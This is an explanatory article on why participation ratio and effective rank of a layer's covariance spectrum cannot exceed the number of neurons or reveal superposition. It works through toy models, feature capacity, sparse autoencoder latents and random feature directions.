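# Why covariance-spectrum dimension measures cannot exceed layer width or reveal superposition

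## What do participation ratio and effective rank measure, and what is superposition?

Participation ratio and effective rank are statistics that summarise how many directions a set of measurements varies along. Neuroscientists apply them to brain recordings, and machine learning researchers apply them to the layers of artificial neural networks. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network can store more separate pieces of information in a layer than the layer has neurons, by representing them along overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in small networks they trained for the purpose.

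Both subjects start from the same picture of a layer. For each input, a layer of m neurons produces m numbers, its activations, which form a vector h. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and f_i is the value of feature i on that input. In the additive model every feature has a fixed direction w_i, itself a list of m numbers, and the layer adds f_i times w_i to its activations. With d features in all,

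h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d = Wf,

where W is the matrix with the feature directions as its columns. (Papers disagree about the letters, and some use m and d the other way round.) A feature can be a very complicated function of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear.

The claim that trained networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. A fair amount of evidence supports it, but it is still a hypothesis, and networks can also store information in non-linear ways. Most work on superposition also assumes that features are sparse, meaning that each feature is zero on most inputs and active with some small probability p. For example, a feature that represents dogs would be zero on most sentences, because few sentences mention a dog.

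### The covariance spectrum and its two summaries

Running T inputs through a layer of m neurons produces T points in a space with one axis per neuron. We subtract each neuron's average to center the points on the origin, then compute the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons, and its other entries measure how much each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal directions of the points, all at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_m, form the covariance spectrum, and their sum is the total variance of the neurons.

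If three neurons each have variance 2 and every pair has covariance 1, the spectrum of their covariance matrix is (4, 1, 1). The eigenvalue 4 belongs to the direction in which all three neurons rise and fall together, and the two 1s belong to the plane at right angles to it. The rank of the matrix, which counts the nonzero eigenvalues, is 3. But two thirds of the variance lies along a single line, so 3 seems too high as a count of the dimensions the activity occupies, and 1 is clearly too low.

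Participation ratio (PR) settles on a number in between by dividing the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k² = (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2.

Effective rank first turns the eigenvalues into shares of the total, p_k = λ_k / Σ λ_j, here 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. It then takes the Shannon entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads, and exponentiates it:

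effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k) = exp(0.868) ≈ 2.38.

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both formulas return k. If all m are equal, so that the cloud is isotropic, both return m, the maximum. Otherwise, participation ratio is smaller than effective rank because it squares the eigenvalues, which gives the large ones more weight. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, places both in one family of entropy-based measures. It recommends effective rank for general use and the participation ratio formula as a more conservative estimate.

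The advantage over plain rank is stability. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe participation ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Add one tiny eigenvalue to a spectrum and the rank jumps by a whole unit, while participation ratio barely moves. Since noise makes almost every eigenvalue of a real layer slightly positive, rank alone would usually just return the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues also pass on a rule of thumb: if participation ratio is 10, the ten largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80 percent of the variance. (In the small example above, the top two account for 83 percent.)

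A low value doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons are correlated, because it can also come from unequal variances. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* states that independent firing rates make all the eigenvalues equal, which is true only if the neurons also have equal variances. Three uncorrelated neurons with variances 4, 1 and 1 have the same spectrum as the correlated trio above, and so the same participation ratio of 2.

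### Where the measures came from

Physicists used the participation ratio long before anyone applied it to a neural network. Weaire and Williams (1976), in *New numerical approach to the Anderson localization problem*, computed it for electrons in disordered materials, where the question is whether an electron's wave spreads over many atoms or stays trapped around a few. There the formula uses the wave's weight on each atom instead of variances, so it measures how many atoms the wave effectively occupies, just as the covariance version measures how many dimensions the variance effectively occupies.

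Neuroscientists later applied it to simultaneous recordings of many neurons, and later papers often cite *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017) by Gao, Trautmann and colleagues for that use. They reviewed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects and found that a handful of dimensions usually captured much of the variance; one entry has 12 dimensions for 993 recorded units. They also proved that a simple task limits the dimensionality of the activity, however many neurons the experimenter records, so the measure depends on the inputs as well as on the neurons.

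Effective rank comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of matrix rank that an optimisation algorithm could reduce gradually, which ordinary rank does not allow because it takes only whole values. Their motivating case was a pair of strongly correlated Gaussian variables. The covariance matrix has rank 2, but nearly all the variance lies along one line. With a correlation of 0.9, for instance, the effective rank is about 1.22. According to Del Giudice, two other groups independently developed the same index under different names, and ecologists had been using the exponential of entropy for decades to count the "effective number of species" in a habitat.

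The effective rank of a set of activations depends on which matrix it is computed from. Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank on the singular values of a matrix, but did not say which matrix to use. For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalues. For the centred table of activations, with one row per input, they are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, which makes the shares more even and the effective rank larger. For example, the covariance spectrum (4, 1, 1) gives an effective rank of 2.38, while its square roots, (2, 1, 1), give 2.83 for the same data.

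Both versions are in current use. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) computes effective rank from covariance eigenvalues and also reports participation ratio. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses singular values of mean-centred activations, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses singular values of each batch of activations, then averages over batches. Comparing effective ranks across these papers would be a mistake. Del Giudice advises always specifying where the eigenvalues come from. From here on, effective rank means the version computed from covariance eigenvalues.

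### Superposition

People often describe superposition as "more features than dimensions". This is the right intuition but a poor test, because it doesn't specify what it takes for a layer to have a feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines superposition for a set of features by two conditions, interference and recoverability. Interference means that each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. Recoverability means that a single decoder, a function from activations back to feature values, can read every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

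They score the decoder on each feature by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reading) / (variance of the feature).

A decoder that reads the feature perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the activations and always guesses the feature's average scores 0. A feature counts as recoverable at tolerance ε if its score is at least 1 − ε. The score uses the average error over inputs, so a decoder can fail badly on a few rare inputs and still meet this threshold.

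Why insist on overlapping directions, rather than just looking for neurons that respond to several things? Such neurons, known as polysemantic neurons, are very common, and superposition is the best-known explanation for them. But they can arise without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the simplest case. Put "French" on one neuron and "dog" on another, then rotate the two directions by 45 degrees. One neuron now carries (f_1 − f_2)/√2 and the other (f_1 + f_2)/√2, so each responds to both features. Yet the directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores both values exactly. The muddle is a matter of which axes one looks along. (The rotation leaves the covariance eigenvalues alone too, so participation ratio and effective rank are the same before and after.)

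The distinction matters in practice because a change of axes can undo the rotation, but it cannot give each feature its own dimension when features outnumber dimensions. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers and grantmakers conflate the two ideas, and warns that a method advertised as solving superposition may only handle the easy, rotated case.

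The definition does not strictly require more features than neurons, since two features at 60 degrees to each other on a pair of neurons would satisfy it. The case that matters for counting is d greater than m. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other, so some of the features must then overlap. Whether they can still be recovered depends on how often they are active together and on what kind of decoder is available.

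### Two features on one neuron

The smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, has one neuron and two features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer encodes them in opposite directions, so that h = f_1 − f_2. The decoder uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It estimates f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(−h).

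| f_1 | f_2 | Probability | h | Reading of f_1 | Reading of f_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder fails only in the bottom row, where the features cancel and it misses both. Each feature therefore has a mean squared error of p². Its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

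R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. As the features become rarer, one neuron gets arbitrarily close to representing both.

A linear decoder, which may only multiply h by a constant and add another, does much worse. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f_1 and h. The covariance of f_1 with h is p(1 − p), and h has variance 2p(1 − p), since it combines two independent features. So

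R² = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2,

whatever the value of p. The best linear reading of f_1 turns out to be p + h/2. When only the first feature is active it gives roughly a half instead of 1, and when only the second is active it gives roughly minus a half instead of 0. Making the features sparser does not help, because the interference shrinks only in step with the signal. The ReLU works because it deletes the negative half of the line, where all the interference from the other feature sits. A researcher who tried only linear readouts here might wrongly conclude that the neuron held neither feature properly.

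Sharing the neuron also lowers the expected error when p is below one half. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero gives a total expected error of p, while sharing gives 2p². At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is fifty times smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that this arrangement emerges in training. When features were dense, their small networks with a ReLU at the output stored only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones, at first in opposite pairs like this one. Networks without the ReLU never stored extra features.

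### From toy models to real layers

In a toy model the experimenter chooses the features and can inspect W, but in a trained language model the features are unknown and have to be inferred from activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) uses a plain version. The encoder computes D numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), where D is larger than m, and the decoder adds up the dictionary directions weighted by those numbers. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total size of z, which pushes most entries to zero. Each dictionary entry, together with its activation, is called a latent. Researchers hope that latents match the network's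 features, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it. The paper then counts latents with an entropy formula, much as effective rank counts directions.

The single neuron above gives reason to doubt that participation ratio and effective rank count a layer's features. Its covariance spectrum has one eigenvalue, so both measures equal 1, although a ReLU can read two features from it. Bereska and colleagues make the general point that these measures count significant dimensions and do not directly measure how many features share each neuron. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) investigates how wide a layer must be to store a given number of features, and distinguishes representing a feature along a direction from being able to read it back linearly. Someone studying a trained network starts with a fixed width and wants to know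 how many features the layer holds. The two measures are appealing for this purpose because a covariance spectrum takes only a few lines of code, while an SAE requires training and many choices.

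## Why can no such measure exceed the number of neurons?

Participation ratio and effective rank count directions at right angles to each other, and a space with m axes can hold at most m of these. The proof that neither measure can exceed m takes a few lines of algebra and shows which step would have to fail for a measure to give a higher count.

### At most m eigenvalues

The centred activations form a matrix X with one row for each of the T inputs and one column for each of the m neurons. The covariance matrix C = X^T X / T is m × m, so it has m eigenvalues, however many inputs there are.

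The number of inputs sets a second limit. Centring makes the rows of X add up to zero, so each row is minus the sum of the others, and at most T − 1 rows are independent. C has the same rank as X. Writing r for the number of nonzero eigenvalues, we get

r ≤ min(m, T − 1).

Someone who runs 100 sentences through a layer of 4,096 neurons will therefore find at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues. (Small samples also bias participation ratio, which is the problem Chun and colleagues set out to correct.)

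This argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about features, so it holds whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true. If the additive model h = Wf does hold, then C = W Σ_f W^T, where Σ_f is the d by d covariance matrix of the feature values and C is still m by m.

### From the eigenvalues to the two measures

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that for any two lists of r numbers, (Σ a_k b_k)² ≤ (Σ a_k²)(Σ b_k²), with equality only when one list is a multiple of the other. Let the first list be the nonzero eigenvalues and the second a row of ones. Then

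(Σ λ_k)² ≤ r Σ λ_k²,

and dividing both sides by Σ λ_k² gives PR ≤ r ≤ m. To reach m, all m eigenvalues have to be equal.

It is also easy to work out how far short of the limit a given spectrum falls. If the nonzero eigenvalues have mean μ and standard deviation s, their sum is rμ and the sum of their squares is r(μ² + s²), so

PR = r / (1 + s²/μ²).

For the spectrum (4, 1, 1), the mean is 2 and s² is 2, so the participation ratio is 3/1.5 = 2, as before. A layer of 512 neurons whose eigenvalues have a standard deviation equal to their mean would have a participation ratio of 256.

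Effective rank needs a different inequality, ln x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Let H be the entropy of the shares p_k. Then

H − ln r = Σ p_k ln(1/(r p_k)) ≤ Σ p_k (1/(r p_k) − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0.

So H is at most ln r, and its exponential is at most r. Equality again requires every share to be 1/r. Roy and Vetterli likewise proved that effective rank cannot exceed ordinary rank. The limit also applies when effective rank is computed from the singular values of the activation table, since a table with m columns has at most m singular values.

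Would some other summary of the same spectrum do better? The natural place to look is the family of Hill numbers, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, which Bereska and colleagues write as

N_q = (Σ p_k^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The order q sets how much weight the large shares get. Order 0 counts the nonzero shares, which for a covariance spectrum is the rank. Order 1 is the effective rank, taken as a limit because the exponent is undefined there. Order 2 is the participation ratio. As q goes to infinity, the formula approaches 1 divided by the largest share. The spectrum (4, 1, 1) gives 3, 2.38, 2 and 1.5 at these four orders.

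One argument covers every positive order other than 1. The r nonzero shares have an average of 1/r. For q above 1, the function x^q curves upwards, so the average of p_k^q is at least (1/r)^q, and Σ p_k^q is at least r^(1 − q). Raising both sides to the negative power 1/(1 − q) reverses the inequality and gives N_q ≤ r. For q between 0 and 1, the function curves downwards, so Σ p_k^q is at most r^(1 − q). The exponent 1/(1 − q) is now positive and preserves the inequality, so again N_q ≤ r. Negative orders can exceed r, but they grow without bound whenever an eigenvalue approaches zero, so they are useless as counts.

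Each measure is at most the number of nonzero shares that go into its formula. The m eigenvalues of a covariance matrix therefore give at most m, for any q ≥ 0. The same formulas can give larger answers when the shares belong to something more numerous than neurons, which is how Bereska and colleagues' count over dictionary latents exceeds the layer width.

### The feature-by-feature matrix has the same spectrum

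The same limit applies to the d by d matrix W^T W, which can be computed in a toy model, where W is known. This is the Gram matrix of the feature directions. Its entries are their inner products, which measure how much the features interfere with each other. It has d eigenvalues instead of m, but at most m of them are nonzero, and those are exactly the nonzero eigenvalues of the m by m matrix WW^T.

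To see why, suppose W^T W v = λv with λ not zero. Multiplying both sides by W gives

WW^T (Wv) = λ (Wv).

The vector Wv is nonzero, because W^T W v = λv is nonzero. So λ is also an eigenvalue of WW^T, with eigenvector Wv. The same argument works in the other direction, and multiplying by W or W^T keeps these eigenvectors independent. *Matrix Rank Relations* (2021) gives the general fact that AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues whenever both products exist.

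*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane. "Heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to that plane. All five directions have length 1. The 3 by 3 matrix WW^T has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 2, and the 5 by 5 Gram matrix has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2, 2, 0 and 0. The two zeros correspond to combinations of feature values that cancel and produce no activation, such as equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors.

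Zero eigenvalues add nothing to either measure, so both matrices have a participation ratio of 25/8.5, or about 2.94, and an effective rank of about 2.97. The number of features, five, appears only as the size of the Gram matrix, and writing down that matrix requires already knowing how many features there are.

These figures describe the covariance of h when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For any other feature covariance, replacing W with W Σ_f^(1/2) gives the same result. Switching to the T by T matrix of inner products between inputs, XX^T / T, doesn't help either. With a thousand neurons and a million inputs, this matrix is a million by a million, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as C.

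### Dividing m dimensions among more than m features

The weights of a toy model permit a more direct question than the spectrum does, namely what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues defined this fraction as

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1. Two features of equal length in opposite directions have 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each.

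In their trained networks, the fractions clustered at 2/3 for features arranged in a triangle, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. Multiplying each fraction by the number of features in its shape gives a whole number of dimensions (2, 3 and 2). The five-feature arrangement above also appeared in training, with three features at 2/3 and two at 1/2, which add up to 3. Elhage and colleagues observed empirically that the fractions sum to the number of dimensions when the network packs its features efficiently.

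Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved the inequality behind that observation in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. The fractions of all the features sum to at most the rank of W, which is at most m. Scherlis and colleagues call the fraction a feature's capacity and write the formula differently, but Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas are equivalent by multiplying the numerator and denominator of D_i by ‖w_i‖².

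Ivanov and colleagues give a shorter proof, which is quite elementary when written in the eigenbasis of WW^T. Let λ_1 to λ_r now be the nonzero eigenvalues of WW^T, and let a_ik be the component of w_i along the k-th eigenvector.

1. The squared length of w_i is Σ_k a_ik², and the sum of its squared inner products with all features is Σ_k λ_k a_ik².
2. Cauchy–Schwarz gives (Σ_k a_ik²)² ≤ (Σ_k λ_k a_ik²)(Σ_k a_ik²/λ_k).
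3. Dividing by the first factor on the right gives D_i ≤ Σ_k a_ik²/λ_k.
4. Adding up a_ik² over all the features gives λ_k, because that is what the k-th eigenvalue of WW^T measures. So the right-hand sides of step 3 add up to Σ_k λ_k/λ_k = r.

Each direction has exactly one dimension to give away, however many features want a piece of it.

The D_i can sum to less than the number of neurons. Two unit-length features 60 degrees apart in a plane each have D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, for a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2. Scherlis and colleagues show that the sum reaches its maximum only when the features fall into groups at right angles to each other and each group is a tight frame in its own subspace, meaning that the group's WW^T is a multiple of the identity there. The triangle and the opposite pair are both tight frames.

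In practice, the fractions sum to nearly m, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues found this across 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, with a slight shortfall when features were very sparse. The average fraction therefore ranged from about 1/64 in the narrowest networks to about 1/2 in the widest.

The ceiling on the sum does not limit the number of features. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any list of fractions between 0 and 1 that adds up to m can be achieved by some W. A layer of 100 neurons could give 40 features one dimension each and divide the other 60 dimensions among a million more features.

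One basic move in the proof splits a feature in two. Given a W for which WW^T is the identity and an angle θ, it replaces the direction w with two directions, cos θ · w and −sin θ · w. Because cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, WW^T does not change, so every other feature keeps its fraction and the two new ones divide the old fraction between them. At 45 degrees, the new features point in opposite directions and each gets half. Repeating the move can add any number of features, but it doesn't guarantee that a decoder can recover them all, and a dozen features along a single line would be hard to tell apart.

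### The same limit on linear readouts

Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, the fraction D_i is also the squared correlation between feature i and a reading taken along its own direction, so it measures how well that reading recovers the feature. They suspected, without checking the algebra, that using the best possible linear reading instead would give an alternative definition of capacity whose total is exactly the rank of W.

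They were right, as a short calculation shows. With unit variances, the covariance of h is WW^T and the covariance of f_i with h is w_i. The standard regression formula gives the best linear R² for feature i as Σ_k a_ik²/λ_k, which is the right-hand side of step 3. So the best linear R² scores of all the features add up to r. In the five-feature example, they are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2. The last two scores are for the opposite features on a single neuron, and they match the ceiling calculated directly earlier.

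If every feature must reach a linear R² of at least 1 − ε, an m-neuron layer can therefore hold at most m/(1 − ε) uncorrelated features. With ε = 0.1, a layer of 900 neurons can hold at most 1,000.

This result is consistent with one that Shi and colleagues review, in which one linear map reads a number of features that grows exponentially with the width, provided that only a fixed number are active at once. The two results use different standards of accuracy. The second permits a fixed absolute error, for instance 0.1 on features with values between −1 and 1. An on-off feature that is active on one input in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. If the reading is off by the permitted 0.1 on every input, its mean squared error is 0.01, ten times that variance, and its R² is about −9, which is worse than always guessing the average.

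A nonlinear decoder's total R² can exceed the layer's width. At p = 0.1, the ReLU decoder reached an R² of 0.89 on each of the two features stored on one neuron, for a total of 1.78 from a layer of width 1.

### Do the latents of a sparse autoencoder obey the limit?

Bereska and colleagues encountered the rank limit while trying to fix a weakness in their counting method. When a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, one feature of the network may split into several latents, which inflates the count. Latents that always fire together may be parts of the same feature, so the researchers tried to find these dependencies with an eigenvalue decomposition of the latents' co-occurrence matrix.

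A count based on the covariance spectrum would sensibly treat duplicate latents as one, since two exact copies have a 2 by 2 covariance matrix with only one nonzero eigenvalue. But the paper rejects this approach because "covariance matrices have rank at most N (the neuron count)", which would make superposition beyond the width impossible to detect. An appendix repeats the point for sparse autoencoders: expanding N neurons into a larger dictionary still yields a covariance matrix of rank at most N. The paper suggests mutual information between latents, or hierarchical clustering of co-occurrence patterns, as alternatives.

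Whether that reason is correct depends on which numbers go into the matrix. A sparse autoencoder computes several sets of them in turn:

| Quantity | Formula | Numbers per input | Largest possible covariance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | h | m | m |
| Encoder output before the ReLU | W_enc h + b | D | m |
| Latents | z = ReLU(W_enc h + b) | D | D |
| Rebuilt activations | W_dec z | m | m |

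With few inputs, T − 1 may be the tighter limit in every row. The second row is a linear readout plus a constant. Its covariance is W_enc C W_enc^T, and multiplying C by other matrices cannot raise its rank, so even a million such readouts of 500 neurons vary in at most 500 independent ways. The rebuilt activations are vectors of m numbers, so their covariance is m by m however they were computed.

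The latents themselves are different, because the ReLU comes between them and h. One neuron is enough to show it. Let h be 1 with probability q, −1 with probability q, and 0 otherwise, with q strictly between 0 and 1/2. Give the autoencoder two latents,

z_1 = ReLU(h) and z_2 = ReLU(−h),

and let the decoder compute z_1 − z_2, which rebuilds h perfectly. This fits the architecture that Bereska and colleagues use, including their choice to give the encoder and decoder the same weights.

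Each latent is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q − q². The two are never active together, so their covariance is 0 − q² = −q². The covariance matrix therefore has q − q² on the diagonal and −q² off it, and its eigenvalues are

λ_1 = q and λ_2 = q(1 − 2q).

Both eigenvalues are positive, so the latents' covariance matrix has rank 2, even though the layer has one neuron. In the earlier example with two sparse features, q = p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1. The participation ratio is then about 1.98 for the latents and 1 for h.

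The first eigenvector corresponds to the difference between the latents, z_1 − z_2, which equals h. The second corresponds to their sum, z_1 + z_2, which equals the absolute value of h. The sum adds a dimension because it is not a linear function of h. If h were never 0, its absolute value would always be 1, so the second eigenvalue would be 0 and the rank would be 1.

So the rank constraint that Bereska and colleagues cite does not apply to the latents as their equations define them. It would apply if they had built the matrix from activations, encoder outputs before the ReLU, or reconstructed activations. The appendix describes its input only as "the activation matrix". Their eigenvalue approach may still have other problems, but the rank constraint does not rule it out.

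However, a measure can exceed the width without counting features correctly. Suppose one neuron carries a single graded quantity h that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The latents ReLU(h), ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(h − 2) then have a covariance matrix of rank 3, although there is only one quantity to represent.

The limit of m therefore applies to the effective dimension of an m-dimensional vector's second-order statistics, meaning its variances and covariances. It does not come from using eigenvalues. A nonlinear step before the covariance removes the limit, as the ReLU does here. Fourth-order statistics can also remove it, because m neurons have m(m + 1)/2 pairwise products.

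The intrinsic dimension that nonlinear methods estimate also cannot exceed the number of neurons, because it is the dimension of the possibly curved surface on which the activations lie, and a surface inside an m-dimensional space has dimension at most m. For the two latents, intrinsic dimension also differs from the rank of the covariance. If h varies continuously, (z_1, z_2) moves along one axis when h is positive and along the other when h is negative, tracing an L. The covariance of those points has rank 2, but the L has intrinsic dimension 1 because it is a bent line.

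## Why do many superposed features spread variance almost evenly over all directions?

The participation ratio of a layer with m neurons can be far below its maximum of m, but it tends to be close to m when the layer stores many features in superposition. Features that interfere with each other as little as possible have to spread out over all the available directions, so the variance spreads out too.

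### Participation ratio as a measure of total overlap

Take d features with independent values, the same variance σ², and directions of length 1. The feature covariance matrix is then σ² times the identity, so C = σ²WW^T. (Unequal variances or correlated features can lower the participation ratio a great deal.)

Participation ratio needs two totals. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of C, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each direction contributes its squared length of 1 to it, so the trace is σ²d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the trace of C². Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged, so

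tr(C²) = σ⁴ tr(WW^T WW^T) = σ⁴ tr(W^T W W^T W) = σ⁴ Σ_ij ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²,

where ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ is the inner product of two directions, here the cosine of the angle between them. The variance σ² cancels in the ratio:

PR = d² / Σ_ij ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

The d terms with i = j each equal 1. If I stands for the sum of all the others, which is the total interference, then

PR = d² / (d + I).

For fixed d, the participation ratio depends on the arrangement of features only through their total interference, I. Pushing features apart so that I falls therefore always raises the participation ratio.

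We already know that PR is at most m. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives

I ≥ d(d − m)/m.

Shi and colleagues credit this classical bound to Welch (1974) and to Benedetto and Fickus (2003), and prove it with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also proves the cap on participation ratio. For equal-variance features with unit-length directions, the two bounds are the same inequality. Minimising total interference therefore maximises participation ratio, which is exactly m when interference is at its minimum.

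All m eigenvalues are equal at that point, so WW^T is d/m times the identity and the features form a tight frame. Such an arrangement exists for every d ≥ m. By Scherlis and colleagues' result on capacity, we can choose a W for which WW^T is the identity and every feature has capacity m/d. A feature's capacity in such a W equals its squared length, so all the directions are equally long and we can rescale them to length 1.

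Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, explain that tight frames share a useful property with sets of perpendicular axes. Multiplying each w_i by its inner product with any vector x, adding the results, and dividing by d/m gives back x. The squared inner products of x with all the features therefore add up to d/m times the squared length of x, whichever way x points, so the features cover every direction in the layer equally.

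When the number of features d is at most the layer width m, the features can all be orthogonal, with zero total interference. If they also have equal variance, the participation ratio is d, the correct count. Once d exceeds m, the arrangements that minimize total interference all give a participation ratio of m.

### Five features in two dimensions and in three

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five equally important features in two dimensions. With each feature active 5 percent of the time, the directions settled into a regular pentagon. Each direction then has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees, with cosines of 0.309 and −0.809. The four squared overlaps are 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655, which add up to 1.5. Over five features this gives I = 7.5, exactly the minimum of 5 × 3/2. The covariance is 2.5σ² times the identity, and

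PR = 25 / (5 + 7.5) = 2.

Minimizing the total overlap doesn't guarantee that every pair of features is well separated. Welch also showed that the largest overlap among d unit vectors in m dimensions must be at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This is 0.61 for five vectors in a plane, but the pentagon's worst pairs overlap by 0.81. Only an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair overlaps by the same amount, reaches this bound. The equilateral triangle is one, with every overlap equal to 1/2 in absolute value.

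The rock-paper-scissors and heads-tails arrangement from Ivanov and colleagues has five features in three dimensions, and its total squared overlap is slightly above the minimum. The triangle has 6 ordered pairs, each with a squared overlap of 1/4, which add up to 1.5. The opposite pair adds 2, and features in different groups don't overlap. The total is therefore I = 3.5, whereas the minimum is 5 × 2/3 = 3.33. This small excess is why the participation ratio calculated earlier was 2.94 and not 3.

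A network can settle at a sum of squared overlaps of 3.5, even though 3.33 is possible, because training minimizes a different loss. When only one feature is active, a ReLU removes negative interference, so that interference adds nothing to the loss. Overlaps of −1/2 and +1/2 therefore affect the loss very differently, although their squares are equal. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that separate groups of features at right angles help by limiting how many features can interfere at once. The difference between 3.5 and 3.33 has little effect on the spectrum here, since 2.94 is 98 percent of the maximum.

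### Random directions

Suppose nothing arranges the features at all, and each direction is a random draw from the unit sphere. To find the average squared overlap between two of them, choose m perpendicular axes with w_i as the first. The squared components of w_j along the axes add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each averages 1/m. There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs of different features, so I is about d(d − 1)/m, and

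PR ≈ d² / (d + d(d − 1)/m) = dm/(d + m − 1).

The sign is ≈ because the actual total varies a little from draw to draw. In a large layer the variation is tiny.

Effective rank depends on the whole shape of the spectrum. For large random matrices of this kind, a law that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967 describes it. Let y = m/d, with d at least m, and let x be an eigenvalue divided by the average eigenvalue. Then x lies between (1 − √y)² and (1 + √y)², and its variance is y. The entropy of the shares is ln m minus the average of x ln x. Writing u = x − 1 and expanding,

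average of x ln x = ⟨u²⟩/2 − ⟨u³⟩/6 + ⟨u⁴⟩/12 − …,

where the angle brackets stand for averages over the eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives ⟨u²⟩ = y, ⟨u³⟩ = y² and ⟨u⁴⟩ = 2y² + y³. The first term is y/2, and the y² terms from the next two cancel. In fact everything beyond the first term cancels, and the exact integral is y/2. So

effective rank ≈ m · exp(−m/2d).

For a layer of 768 neurons the two formulas give:

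| Random features (d) | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Eigenvalues, as multiples of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 384 | 466 | 0 to 4 |
| 7,680 | 698 | 731 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 16,384 | 734 | 750 | 0.61 to 1.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 767 | 768 | 0.95 to 1.06 |

The 768 random directions in the first row give a participation ratio only half as large as the 768 that the same number of features at right angles would give. A small random set leaves some parts of the space crowded and others nearly empty, and these differences average out only when there are many more features. A layer with no superposition can therefore have a higher participation ratio than one that packs in ten times as many features at random.

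With m = 768, going from 16,384 features to a million adds only 33 to the participation ratio. Inverting the formula to estimate the number of features d would therefore be unreliable, even if someone knew that the directions were random. A participation ratio of 727 corresponds to about 13,600 features and one of 741 to about 21,000, so a 2 percent difference in the measurement changes the estimate by about half.

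Random directions also produce nearly the least possible interference when the number of features, d, greatly exceeds the number of neurons, m. The average squared overlap is 1/m for random directions, and the lowest possible average is (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). With 16,384 features and 768 neurons, random directions produce only 5 percent more total interference than a tight frame.

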